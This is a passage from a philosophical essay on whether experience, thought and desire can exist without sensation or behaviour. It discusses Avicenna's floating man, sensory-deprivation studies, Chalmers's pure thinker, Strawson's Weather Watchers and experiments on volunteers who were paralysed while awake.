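Almotahari's *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation* proposes a simpler defence. If you know Stefani Germanotta, you know Lady Gaga, whether or not you realise that they are the same woman. Knowing a person or thing differs in this way from knowing a fact about it. Almotahari restates the argument in terms of knowing things: I know myself directly, I do not know my body directly, and so I am not my body. This version seems to avoid the fallacy. But a materialist can reply that she is her body, and so knows it directly whenever she knows herself. Almotahari answers that we know our bodies only through the senses, including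 the internal ones. That seems true of knowing something as a body, but it leaves open whether what we know as "I" is a body.

Being able to conceive of a self without a body also does not show that one could exist. Descartes, who made a similar argument in the seventeenth century, connected the two by claiming that God could separate any two things that Descartes clearly understood apart from each other. Adamson and Benevich suggest that Avicenna's God could likewise create the floating man. Kaukua replies that, for Avicenna, the world follows necessarily from God's nature and could not have been different. He reads the floating man as an impossible scenario meant to draw attention to our actual awareness of ourselves. On that reading, the case is not evidence that a self could exist without a body. Almotahari adds that even a successful version of the argument would not show that anyone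 survives the death of the body.

He ends with a doubt from the philosopher Gareth Evans. To think "I am thinking", rather than just "there is thinking going on", a creature may need to be able to picture a space in which it could move and act. If it gets that ability by perceiving and moving, a man who has never done either may be unable to think about himself. The doubt does not apply to someone who loses the use of his senses after years of having it.

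### A patient with one eye and one ear

The American psychologist William James retold the case of a boy in his mid-teens treated by the German physician Adolf Strümpell. The boy had lost feeling over his whole body, inside and out, and could see with only one eye and hear with only one ear. When the doctors covered the good eye and plugged the good ear, he fell asleep within minutes. His is the closest case in the medical literature to that of Avicenna's imagined man, who stays awake and thinks about himself.

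Experience doesn't necessarily stop when sensation does, even if the person falls asleep. James, in *The Principles of Psychology*, asks whether sleep ever makes us wholly unconscious and says that no rigorous answer is possible. People who wake suddenly often find they were dreaming and soon forget the dream, so a sleeper who remembers nothing may still have experienced something. Strümpell's boy could therefore have been dreaming while he slept.

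The boy may have had hysteria, a diagnosis that doctors then gave to people with paralysis or loss of feeling that no injury explained. James describes patients with this diagnosis, some of whom felt nothing anywhere on their skin. When an experimenter put scissors into a patient's numb hand, her fingers went into the handles and opened and closed them, though she could not say whether she was holding anything. Her brain was still receiving signals from the hand. If the boy's numbness was of this kind, his brain was never short of input.

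The case also fits an ordinary explanation, that light, noise and touch help to keep people awake. The boy had no feeling in his skin to disturb him, so covering one eye and one ear did for him what a dark, quiet bedroom does for other people, only faster. If so, sensation helps to cause wakefulness, and something else, such as a stimulant drug, might take its place.

### Cubicles and flotation tanks

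If that is correct, healthy people with very little to sense should sleep at first, then lie awake once rested and have experiences of some kind. Psychologists at McGill University in Montreal saw roughly this in the early 1950s. Bexton, Heron and Scott published their first results in 1954. They paid 22 male students 20 dollars a day to lie on a bed in a small, lighted room around the clock, with breaks for meals and the toilet. The students wore translucent goggles that let in light but no shapes, and cotton gloves with cardboard cuffs that reached past the fingertips. A foam-rubber pillow around the head and the hum of machinery masked most sounds. Few students lasted more than two or three days.

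The participants slept a lot at first, then grew bored, restless and irritable. All fourteen who described what they saw reported simple images such as dots, lines and changes in brightness. Eleven saw patterns like wallpaper, and seven saw separate figures or objects. Three saw whole scenes, including a procession of squirrels with sacks over their shoulders.

Expectation may explain some of these effects. In 1964, Orne and Scheibe had ten volunteers sign a release form, showed them a tray of emergency drugs and a panic button, and then left each of them for four hours in a well-lit room without sensory deprivation. Ten others spent the same time in the same room after being told they were a control group. The volunteers who had seen the panic button showed more of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation. This is evidence against attributing the McGill reports to lost sensory input alone.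 But students who saw squirrels partly because they expected to see things were still having an experience.

The title of the McGill paper, *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment*, describes the experiment accurately. The students had plenty of light and noise, but it hardly varied. They also felt the mattress, the gloves and their own hunger, and they got up for meals.

In flotation, a person lies in a dark, quiet tank or pool, in water at about skin temperature that contains so much Epsom salt that the body floats without effort. Hruby and colleagues (2024) had 50 healthy people spend an hour floating and, on another occasion, an hour on a warm waterbed in a dark, quiet room. The volunteers felt that the edges of their bodies had dissolved more often when floating than on the waterbed, and their sense of time was more distorted. They were also more relaxed after floating.

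People still feel their bodies while floating, however. In a 2018 study, Feinstein and colleagues compared 90 minutes of floating with 90 minutes of watching a nature film in 31 people who were unusually afraid of the physical signs of anxiety. Floating lowered their anxiety and blood pressure, and made them more aware of their heartbeat and breathing. The water still touches the skin, and the inner ear still registers gravity, so floaters can tell which way is up. The man Avicenna describes hovers in much the same conditions, so he would probably become aware of his heart before he became aware that he existed.

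Reduced sensation is not unpleasant in itself, either. Garland and colleagues (2024) assigned 75 people with anxiety or depression to six sessions of floating on a fixed schedule, floating for as long and as often as they preferred, or resting in a reclining chair. The average participant completed 85 per cent of the fixed sessions, 89 per cent of the flexible ones and 74 per cent of those in the chair, and floating caused no serious harm. The McGill students may have suffered more from days of monotony than from the loss of any particular sensation.

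All these volunteers stayed conscious for long stretches, so experience does not need varied or strong sensation. None of the studies could show whether it needs any sensation at all, because every participant could still feel their own body.

### Dreaming and ketamine

Sleep reduces the effect of nearly all the senses at once. Bayne and colleagues explain that chemical changes in the dreaming brain keep much sensory input from reaching the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and also inhibit the nerve cells that drive the muscles. Some signals still get in. In 1958, Dement and Wolpert sprayed cold water on sleepers during rapid eye movement sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. When they woke the sleepers, water had appeared in 42 per cent of the dreams, whereas a tone appeared in only 9 per cent.

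The anaesthetic ketamine blocks the senses more thoroughly. At certain doses it blocks signals from inside the body as well as outside, so surgeons can operate, yet patients may have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. Sarasso and colleagues (2015) gave 18 healthy volunteers enough propofol, xenon or ketamine to make them unresponsive, with six people on each drug. The volunteers given propofol or xenon had nothing to report afterwards, while all six given ketamine described vivid dreams.

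As with the earlier interviews after anaesthesia, some of these dreams may have begun only as the drug wore off. Ketamine also changes activity throughout the brain, so it does not isolate the effect of stopping input. But people woken at many different points in the night also report dreams, and it is hard to believe that all of those dreams happened at the moment of waking. Experience almost certainly continues when very little input reaches the cortex.

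Experience can also arise without the sense organs, as it seems to have done in the blind patient with electrodes in his visual cortex. Bayne and colleagues note that stimulating the cortex can make people hear and feel things too, including sensations from inside the body. This is good evidence that input from the sense organs is a replaceable cause of sensory experience, not part of the experience itself.

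Dreams and ketamine visions show that people can have experiences without current sensory input, but not that experience can do without the senses altogether. These experiences are still sensory, full of colours, voices and sensations of falling, and they draw on the past. What a person dreams of seems to depend on which senses she once had. People who have been blind from birth do not generally report seeing things in their dreams, though they do report sounds, touches and smells. It is therefore unclear what experience would be left for someone who never had any senses.

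### Someone who never had any senses

No human is known to have learned to think without ever having had any senses. Helen Keller, sometimes mentioned as an example, lost her sight and hearing in infancy but kept touch, smell and taste. Chalmers thinks that a human born without any senses, including those that monitor the body, would very probably never learn to think, at least with today's medicine. With no medical case to study, the discussion of whether such a thinker is possible in principle depends on argument.

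Chalmers calls his target the sense-thought thesis: thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He counts something as sensing if it involves input from the environment, rich sensory experience or picture-like representation, so that an opponent can defend the thesis by appealing to any of the three. A pure thinker is a being that thinks, has never been able to sense and does not even have mental imagery. If one is possible, the thesis is false. His argument runs as follows:

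1. We can conceive of a pure thinker without any obvious contradiction. It might judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
2. If we can conceive of something in this way, it is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. No one has found a good reason to think otherwise.
4. Therefore, a pure thinker is possible.

Chalmers spends most of his effort on premise 3. He considers the possibility that thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses, much as water turned out to be H2O. Something that merely looked and tasted like water would not be water. Likewise, if thinking did involve the senses, a pure thinker would only be doing something that resembled thinking, which Chalmers jokingly calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking is so closely tied to the human case, and adds that a being that schminked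 would be on a par with us in most ways that matter.

The view he opposes goes back to Aristotle, who said that the soul never thinks without an image, and Hume later held that all our simple ideas come from impressions. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the view a modern form, known as the symbol grounding problem. On his account, a symbol such as "red" gets its meaning from a causal connection to seeing red, and symbols mean nothing to a system that only shuffles them. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and Prinz, the critic of Noë, go further and argue that even abstract human concepts have a sensory basis. On such a view, thinking of the number two might involve traces of having seen or handled pairs of things.

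Chalmers accepts that some concepts depend on the senses but denies that all do. He says recent reviews of the psychological evidence favour a mixture, with concepts in abstract areas such as mathematics relying on representations that belong to no particular sense. He also finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on the environment, the body or action, but sees only weak support for extending these claims to all thought. Evidence that all human concepts grew out of perception would not show that every possible thinker's concepts must.

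Chalmers's reply to the evidence is stronger than his premise 2. An opponent can say that we find pure thinkers conceivable only because we know so little about what thinking requires, just as people who knew no chemistry could have conceived of water without hydrogen. Chalmers grants that his case is not conclusive, and that science might yet uncover a hidden nature that ties at least human thought to the senses. But he does establish that those who say every kind of thought must be sensory have the burden of proving it, and they have not yet done so.

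A pure thinker could think "I think, therefore I am" and suppose that something outside it was causing its thoughts, but it could not fully understand redness, pain or loudness, or know what dancing is like. It could think of a particular person only by description, such as "whoever is causing this thought". Chalmers compares its picture of the world outside its mind to a scientific theory that gives only the relations between quantities.

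The pure thinker is much better evidence about thought than about consciousness. Chalmers supposes that his pure thinkers are conscious and experience their own reasoning. But he points out in a note that his argument does not require this, because a pure thinker is compatible with the view that all experience is sensory, provided a being can think without being conscious. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel argued that thinking has an experiential character of its own by imagining a mathematician called Zoe, who has no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotion. Zoe once had sensory experiences and still processes sensory information, so she is more like an adult who has lost feeling than a pure thinker. If Kriegel is wrong, a being that had never sensed anything might prove theorems with no experience at all.

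Chalmers uses the argument mainly to reply to those who say that language models cannot think because they have no senses. He does not argue that the models do think.

### What a person can still do

Avicenna's man is an agent in the sense used here, because he considers whether he exists and settles the question by thinking about it. In 1975 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a similar case, in which she floats in tepid water, unable to see, speak or feel anything, and tells herself "I won't let this happen again!" She used the case to argue that the word "I" does not refer to anything, a conclusion that Almotahari rejects. Her words are also a resolution, which commits her to act once she is out of the water.

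Some of the McGill students similarly tried to review their coursework or solve problems they had made up, but they could not concentrate for long and let their thoughts wander. A few had periods when they could think of nothing. On the whole, the students also did worse than a comparison group on mental tests. Since they could still think and choose what to attempt, the monotony seems to have weakened their control over their thoughts without destroying it.

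Loss of sensation affects bodily action differently from thinking. Strümpell's boy could still move his limbs. James reports that when the doctors covered the boy's eyes and told him to hold up his arm, he raised it easily. After a minute or two it began to tremble and sink, but he insisted that he was still holding it up. When they held his hand still, he believed that he was opening and closing it. He could still try to do things, but without sight or feeling he could not tell whether he had done them. The floating man does not need sight or feeling to check, because his one action is thinking that he exists.

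## Imagined beings that feel but cannot act

Strümpell's boy could move although he felt nothing, and philosophers have imagined the reverse, beings who feel a great deal but show none of it. Most did so to attack behaviourism, the view that to have a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. On this view, to be in pain is to be apt to wince, groan, rub the sore spot and say that it hurts. A person in pain need not be doing any of this at the moment, just as a sugar lump is soluble even when dry. If behaviourism is true, no creature could have experiences and lack all dispositions to behave.

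Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, traces the strictest version, logical behaviourism, to a group of Viennese philosophers around 1930. Whitehead and Russell had replaced talk of numbers with talk of sets, defining the number two as the set of all two-membered sets. The Viennese hoped to do the same for the mind by translating every statement about it into statements about actual or possible behaviour, but nobody produced the translation. By the 1960s, defenders made a weaker claim, that the meaning of a word like "pain" guarantees some connection with behaviour, for example that people in pain normally say "ouch".

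Putnam thinks that "pain" works like the name of a disease. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. When they found the virus, they concluded that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. "Polio" had always meant the normal cause of the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. On his view, pain is likewise the normal cause of wincing and can occur without its usual effects.

### Spartans who hide their pain

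Putnam imagines a community of super-spartans, adults who have learned to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They do not flinch, sweat or clench their fists, and if they mention that they are in agony, they do so in a pleasant, even voice. They dislike pain as much as anyone, but hide it because their code of conduct demands it.

A behaviourist can still connect the super-spartans' pain to what an observer sees. Speaks (2006), in *Some objections to behaviorism*, lists three connections: the super-spartans talk about their pain, their untrained children cry, and the pain has its usual causes. Putnam removes each of them. He supposes that after millions of years the children are born knowing the language and sharing the code, so they never cry. Another species might feel pain only in a magnetic field that did it no harm. Finally, he describes super-super-spartans, who refuse to talk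 about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may still think to himself that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family.

Behaviourists might object that the story is untestable, and in some sense absurd, because nobody could tell these people from people who really felt nothing. Putnam answers that behaviour is not the only possible evidence. Suppose scientists found waves coming from human brains and learned to decode them into unspoken thoughts. If the same code turned a super-super-spartan's waves into coherent sentences about his pain, chance could not explain the result. We similarly accept that the sun contains cadmium because of the lines in its spectrum, without having sampled it directly.

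The super-super-spartans can still be disposed to show pain, though, just as a sugar lump sealed in plastic is still soluble. One who is in pain will scream if his self-control fails or he abandons the code, and one who is not in pain will not. According to *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, behaviourists usually claimed only that being in one mental state rather than another makes a discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain moans.

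This is a good reply to Putnam, but it relies on other mental states. To say what pain disposes the man to do, we have to mention his wish to protect his family's honour and his belief that screaming would damage it. Speaks notes that behaviourists had already found that they could not analyse one mental state without appealing to others. If we accept the reply, we can still connect pain to behaviour, but we have to give up the hope of defining mental states purely in terms of behaviour.

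### Turning to stone

In sections 283 to 288 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether he could imagine having frightful pains and turning to stone while they lasted. The man who has turned to stone may want to scream but no longer can, whereas the super-spartan chooses not to.

Wittgenstein used the imagined case of a person in pain who turns to stone to ask whether we understand what we have imagined, though people sometimes use it to show that pain does not need behaviour. If I shut my eyes, he asks, how do I know that I have not turned to stone? And if I have, in what sense does the stone have the pains? He thinks we can ascribe pain only to something that behaves like a human being. In his view, a wriggling fly is enough like us for pain to get "a foothold", but a stone is not.

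Ordinarily it makes no sense for me to doubt whether I am in pain. Wittgenstein's last point is that this certainty belongs to a shared practice, in which people cry out and others comfort them. If we remove the practice but suppose that my pain continues, I need some way of recognising the sensation as the same one, and I could be mistaken.

Putnam's reply to the behaviourists also applies here. He warns against confusing the conditions for talking about pain as we do with the conditions for pain to exist. Perhaps nobody could have taught the word "pain" in a world without groans, but it does not follow that nobody there would hurt. A follower of Wittgenstein would say this assumes the point in dispute, that we would still know what "hurt" means without everything that taught us the word. But the man in the example learned the word among other people before he changed, so it is not clear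 why he would stop understanding it when his muscles harden.

The example also removes more than behaviour. A man turned to stone has no working brain, so anyone who thinks experience depends on the brain will expect his pain to stop, whatever they think about the link between pain and behaviour. A better test would remove only the creature's ability to behave and leave everything it needs to feel and think.

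### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs, emotions and desires, and they understand that they live in a world of objects in space. They have never had the physiology for any kind of behaviour, so they are not paralysed, and Strawson adds that they are "not even disposed to behave in any way".

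The table shows what is missing in each case.

| Case | Behaviour | Wish to show the feeling | Capacity to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-spartans | Calm verbal reports only | Outweighed by a wish to hide it | Intact |
| Super-super-spartans | None | Outweighed by a wish to hide it | Intact |
| Person turned to stone | None | May remain | Lost |
| Weather Watchers | None | Not specified | Never present |

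We can set out the argument against behaviourism as follows:

1. We can conceive, without contradiction, of beings that have sensations, thoughts and desires but no disposition to behave.
2. If we can conceive of such beings without contradiction, they are possible.
3. If having a mental state consisted in being disposed to behave, such beings would be impossible.
4. Therefore, having a mental state does not consist in being disposed to behave.

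Premise 3 is the safest. It holds even against the modest behaviourism that can account for the super-spartans, because a Weather Watcher who is enjoying a sunset and one who is bored by it have all the same dispositions to behave, discoverable or not. Premise 1 makes two disputed claims, that the creatures have desires and that they have no dispositions to behave.

### Whether they could want anything

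Strawson's main target was the idea that wanting something is a readiness to act. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on desire, call this the main dogma about the subject and say that most philosophers since Hume have assumed it. The usual version is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes would bring it about, so the Weather Watchers, who cannot act, would want nothing.

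Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker accept that result. According to *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), Atheist Ethicist's blog post on their essay, they think desire requires the possibility of action. They add that someone who wants a thing must not regard every action open to her as useless for getting it. They reject premise 1 by relying on the theory that the Weather Watchers were meant to test. The added condition does not help much, because it concerns what the creature believes. A Weather Watcher who wondered whether dancing brings rain would seem to meet it, even though it could not dance.

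Ordinary human desires provide more useful evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the examples of wishing one had never been born and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. Roughley's *Wanting and Affect* adds a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted by her. If she prompts the apology, she doesn't get what she wanted.

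*Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) argues that desires of this kind can be perfectly serious, because their seriousness can come from our concern for other people. This is one reply to the objection that they are mere wishes, not desires. Suppose your friend has spent years on a theory that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. You want him to be right, so if you understand the theory, you also want the substance to be water, for his sake. You can't do anything about it, and you may not even feel frustrated, but it would be odd to deny that you want it.

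Milligan's example shows that a person can have a particular desire without being disposed to bring about what she wants, but not that a creature could have desires if it had never been able to act on any. The loyal friend in the example has spent his life doing things for people he cares about, and that may be part of what makes his hope a desire.

On Strawson's account, wanting rain is mainly a matter of being pleased if it rains and disappointed if it does not, and the Weather Watchers can feel both. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, objects that somebody might want a thing only while she is unsure of getting it, and lose interest as soon as she learns that it will happen. He suggests that to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in imagining it. A Weather Watcher could also enjoy imagining a thunderstorm.

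Roughley agrees that wanting does not require action, but argues that if we should not generalise from human beings about action, we should not do so about pleasure either. He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost all feelings of pleasure and displeasure but still set standards for the weather and notice when it meets them. For him, wanting rain is the attitude one might express by saying "Let it be the case that it rains." An office cleaner, for example, can want to empty your bin without expecting to enjoy it. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder goes further and identifies desire with a kind of learning from reward. According to the encyclopedia, his theory allows desires in a creature that can neither move nor feel.

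If Roughley or Schroeder is right, a creature's wanting something is not evidence that it has experiences. But the argument against behaviourism does not depend on desire. Even if the critics are right and the Weather Watchers want nothing, the Watchers still see the clouds and feel the cold, and behaviourists were supposed to account for sensations as well.

### Whether they would act if they had legs

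The other disputed part of premise 1 is that the Weather Watchers have no disposition to behave. Perhaps they would dance in the rain if they had legs, and perhaps that counts as a disposition to behave.

Strawson rules this out by restricting triggers, the conditions that bring out a disposition. A trigger may not consist in turning the thing into an agent. Milligan accepts the rule and gives an example. He is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, but a heap of the chemicals that make up his body is not, although it would applaud if someone first arranged it into him.

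How widely the rule applies depends on what "agent" means. Strawson is talking about public behaviour, so a Weather Watcher that counts the days since the last frost is not behaving in his sense. But if thinking on purpose is a way of acting, the Weather Watcher is already an agent, and being able to move would only add to the things it can do.

Milligan himself proposes a second restriction, which deals with this better. It excludes triggers that change someone's beliefs about what is worth bringing about, or about which actions would bring it about. Without it, we could say that Gandhi was disposed to commit mass murder, since he would have tried to if he had come to believe that it was desirable and that the time was right. A creature that has never acted presumably has no beliefs about which of its own movements would work, and would have to acquire them along with the legs. So it now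 has at most a disposition to acquire dispositions.

Milligan notes that some commentators consider this distinction a quibble, citing Smith (1998), *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*. Milligan replies that it matters in ethics, because someone already disposed to cruelty is worse than someone who might become so. That is true, but it supports the distinction in general more than its application to the Weather Watchers.

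Paralysis is a more helpful comparison. Milligan says that a paralysed person keeps her dispositions to act, and that she is frustrated partly because she can't act on them. If a doctor repaired her nerves, she would reach for the glass without any change to her mind. To move around, a Weather Watcher would need legs, nerves to drive them, a part of the brain to send the commands, and a lot of practice. If we found a complete motor system inside one, connected to nothing, we should conclude that it had been disposed to act all along, and so was not one of the creatures Strawson described.

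### From conceiving them to their being possible

Chalmers also needed something like premise 2 for his pure thinker. The usual worry about such a premise is that a story can sound coherent and still hide a contradiction. Behaviourists liked the example of a universe in which every distance doubled at midnight. They argued that this makes no sense, because length is only a relation to a measuring standard, which would have doubled too. Putnam replies that the doubling would have testable consequences. If the speed of light had not doubled as well, light would appear to travel at half its usual speed the next morning. He knows of no convincing example of a hidden contradiction of this kind, and no way of detecting one that does not amount to calling a story nonsense because it cannot be tested.

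The apparent coherence of Strawson's Weather Watchers seems to be enough to refute logical behaviourism, which is a doctrine about what words mean. If the meaning of "she feels cold" guaranteed something about her behaviour, a creature that feels but has no disposition to behave would sound as contradictory as a married bachelor, and it does not. Theories about the underlying nature of experience are harder to refute this way, because we cannot expect to discover what a thing is made of by checking whether a description of it is contradictory. Noë's claim that a perceiver must have bodily skills may be a theory of this kind, and so may Evans's doubt about self-awareness in a creature that cannot picture a space to act in. Strawson does not answer either of them by stipulating that the Weather Watchers understand space.

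In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, when one kitten walked round a striped drum and pulled the other in a small gondola. Both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the walkers put out their paws as a surface approached and avoided an apparent drop, but the riders did not. The riders recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light. The experiment suggests that a young animal learns to guide its movements by sight only if it can move. It could not show whether the riders saw space any differently, because the researchers could test only what the kittens did. It also could not show what would happen to kittens that could not move at all, since the riders could still move their heads.

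We may also conceive of the wrong thing. Someone who tries to imagine a Weather Watcher's life from the inside probably imagines himself stuck in a field, looking up. But that is a paralysed human being, with a human brain and a lifetime of moving about, and a behaviourist can say that this person has plenty of dispositions. Premise 1 is then supported only by the lack of an obvious contradiction in the description, which is weaker support than a vivid picture.

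Putnam's imagined waves would not help much with these creatures either. The waves count as evidence because they can be decoded into a language the super-super-spartans speak, and a species that has never spoken may have no such language. Researchers could find activity that changed as clouds passed over, but that would show only that the creature registers clouds, not that it experiences them.

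### Whether functionalists can allow for them

Functionalists keep the behaviourist's idea that we understand a mental state by its causes and effects, but they include its effects on other mental states. Pain, for example, is a state that injury typically causes, and that typically causes distress, a wish for it to stop and, if nothing outweighs the wish, some attempt to stop it. Putnam sketched a view of this kind in a note to the paper in which he attacked behaviourism. The view easily accounts for the super-super-spartans, who have the distress and the wish but stay silent because of another wish.

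In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), David Lewis imagines a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis thinks this could still be pain, because the man is in the state that plays the role of pain in human beings generally. On this account, whether a state is pain depends on what it typically does in an appropriate population, even if it does something different in an unusual member.

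This makes paralysis easy to deal with. A woman paralysed by a drug belongs to a population in which her brain state makes people cry out, and an hour ago it would have made her cry out too. The inner part of the role is also intact, since she is distressed and wants the pain to stop. The drug has blocked only the last step, where nerve meets muscle.

Appealing to population or history doesn't help with the Weather Watchers, because no state of any member of their species has ever moved anything. Lewis gives human beings some weight in choosing the population, since the concept of pain is ours. So if a Weather Watcher's brain were built like a human one, he could say that it was in the state that makes us wince. He couldn't say this if its brain were quite different. Lewis faced a similar problem with a creature that is mad, alien and the only one of its kind, and replied that we are not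 entitled to stipulate that it is in pain. He could say the same about the Weather Watchers, but that would amount to denying premise 1.

A functionalist can instead rely on the role a state plays inside the mind. A Weather Watcher sees a black cloud and comes to believe that hail is coming. The belief causes dread, the dread keeps the Watcher's attention on the cloud, and relief follows when the cloud passes. Roughley's list of the typical effects of wanting includes several that need no limbs, such as noticing relevant information, fantasising and feeling pleased. A functionalist who accepts such inner effects as sufficient can accept the Weather Watchers.

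If a creature cannot act, functionalists have fewer facts with which to tell its mental states apart. Someone who longs for rain and someone who dreads it both watch the clouds, think about rain a great deal and react strongly when it comes. We can tell longing from dread in human beings because people seek what they long for and avoid what they dread. In a creature that can do neither, the functionalist has to find some other difference, perhaps that it returns to pleasant thoughts and tries to drop unpleasant ones. Strawson can say that longing and dread simply feel different, but functionalists cannot take that difference for granted because it is what they wanted to explain.

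None of this means that minds and behaviour can vary without limit. McGinn observes in *Mind and Behavior* that nobody could have pains that functioned exactly as beliefs do. The Weather Watchers are not a counterexample, because they have no behaviour at all, and so none of the wrong kind.

### What their experience would be for

An evolutionary objection remains even if the functionalist is satisfied. Brains use a lot of energy, in humans about a fifth of what the body consumes at rest. Natural selection can favour a trait only through its effects on survival and reproduction, and a rooted creature's beliefs about the weather would have no such effects. Strawson, in *‘Mental’*, another chapter of the same book, describes the view that systems for controlling behaviour first arose because certain random movements happened to help survival. As these systems became more complex, some of the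 processes inside them became the kind we call mental. If minds began this way, experience without action seems to serve no purpose. Jonas's account of why animals feel fits this view, and the sea squirt's life cycle seems to support it too. The larva swims with a simple brain, then fixes itself to a rock and breaks down much of its nervous system.

These are good reasons not to expect to find any Weather Watchers, but they concern how such a creature could arise, not whether it could exist. A rooted species might descend from animals that moved, and keep its capacity for experience for a time after that capacity stopped being useful. Experience might also be a side effect of something else the creature needed, or somebody might build a Weather Watcher on purpose. On most theories, whether a creature feels cold depends on how it is made now, not on whether feeling cold ever helped its ancestors.

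Some theories do make history part of what a mental state is. The encyclopedia describes a view, held by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, on which a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce action. A state gets such a function from its evolutionary past. A Weather Watcher whose ancestors had never moved would then have no desires, so on this view the evolutionary objection does affect what is possible. Extending the objection to sensations would mean that whether something hurts depends on what happened to earlier generations. A creature that formed by chance and matched a human being atom for atom would then feel nothing. Fred Dretske, who held a theory of this kind about experience, accepted that consequence, but it counts heavily against ruling out the Weather Watchers this way.

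The objection is more useful as a guide to evidence. An oak tree and a paralysed patient may be equally still, but the oak did not descend from animals, and there is no obvious reason why experience would have developed in it. The patient has a brain that evolved to move a body, so the evolutionary argument gives us no reason to doubt that she feels.

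## People paralysed while awake

Unlike the Weather Watchers, who never had anything to move with, a surgical patient given a paralysing drug has working limbs and a lifetime of practice in moving them, but she cannot move them for an hour or so. Anaesthetists paralyse patients every day to keep them still, normally after making them unconscious. A few researchers have taken the same drugs while awake, and some patients have accidentally woken while paralysed. People in both groups have described the experience.

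To move a muscle, the brain sends a signal down a nerve. The nerve ending releases a chemical called acetylcholine, which binds to receptors on the muscle and makes it contract. Neuromuscular blocking drugs interrupt this process. Curare, a South American arrow poison, and modern drugs such as rocuronium and atracurium occupy the receptors without activating them, so acetylcholine can't bind. Succinylcholine activates the receptors and stays bound, so muscles all over the body twitch and then go limp. Very little of these drugs gets from the blood into the brain, and a paralysed person's eyes, ears and skin keep sending their usual signals.

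The heart keeps beating during paralysis because it sets its own rhythm. But the diaphragm and the muscles between the ribs contract only when nerves drive them, so a fully paralysed person stops breathing and would die within minutes unless a ventilator pushed air into the lungs, usually through a tube in the windpipe. The throat muscles fail before the diaphragm does. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, an anaesthesia blog's review of experiments on awake, paralysed people, describes a 1989 study in which six volunteers, including the researchers, took enough curare to need help keeping their airways open, although their diaphragms still worked.

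### Volunteers who took the drugs awake

Anaesthetists began using curare in operations in 1942, and some doctors thought it might dull awareness as well as relax the muscles. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues at the University of Utah ventilate him and give him two and a half times the dose of curare that stops breathing. Afterwards he could describe what they had said and done while he lay motionless. He had felt pain as usual, and the electrical recordings from his scalp had stayed normal. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, counts this among the few accounts of complete, intense paralysis in someone awake, and notes that Smith felt breathless, choked and uneasy as the drug wore off.

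In 1976 John Stevens and colleagues studied vision in people whose eyes could not move. Three of them served as subjects, awake and totally paralysed, and tried to shift their gaze. In *Highly cited publications on vision in which authors were also subjects?*, a post to a mailing list for vision scientists, Agaoglu (2020) remarks that it would be nearly impossible to get approval for this with inexperienced observers, or to get a useful description from them. One of the three reported that, in good light, the scene shifted in the direction he was trying to look. His eyes had not moved, so the image on them had not changed. The experience was hard to describe because the scene seemed to be in a new place without having travelled there.

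In *Visual Experiences during Paralysis*, Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues repeated the test with six volunteers, each paralysed with 20 milligrams of cisatracurium and ventilated. In the light, the volunteers tried to look back and forth between two investigators' faces. Four saw the face they were aiming at as clearly as if they had turned their eyes to it, and one had the illusion that the surroundings moved. In the dark, four saw a point of light move in the direction they were trying to look.

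A common explanation is that the brain keeps a copy of the commands it sends to the muscles, known as an efference copy, and uses it to interpret sensory input. Pandit gives the example of an earthworm, which pulls back when something touches it but somehow discounts the contact caused by its own crawling. If the human brain treats a command to look left as though the eyes had obeyed, an unchanged image will seem to come from further left. Matin partially paralysed volunteers' eye muscles with curare and found that the eye-position signal affected where people saw things in the dark but not in a normally lit room. In the light, it still affected how they matched the position of a sound to that of a lamp.

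*The Experience of Complete Neuromuscular Blockade in Awake Humans*, published by George Topulos, Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett in 1993, gives the fullest account of what complete paralysis does to the mind. The researchers paralysed healthy volunteers without sedating them and used a tight cuff to keep the drug out of one hand, so that the volunteers could signal. The volunteers answered questions promptly and correctly, used a branching questionnaire to say what they needed, and later recalled particular events in the room. The researchers detected no disturbance of consciousness, sensation, memory or the ability to think.

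The same laboratory had already tested breathlessness, which seems to depend on the muscles more than sight does. People under curare can hold their breath for a long time without much discomfort, and many physiologists inferred that breathlessness requires the breathing muscles to contract. Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990), in *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, paralysed four volunteers, ventilated them at a steady rate and raised the carbon dioxide in their blood. The volunteers felt the same hunger for air as they had before paralysis. *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* describes a similar experiment on three people, who received more than 2.5 milligrams of atracurium per kilogram of body weight and then a continuous infusion. Neither the diaphragm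 nor a foot muscle responded when the researchers stimulated its nerve. These volunteers also became breathless as their carbon dioxide rose.

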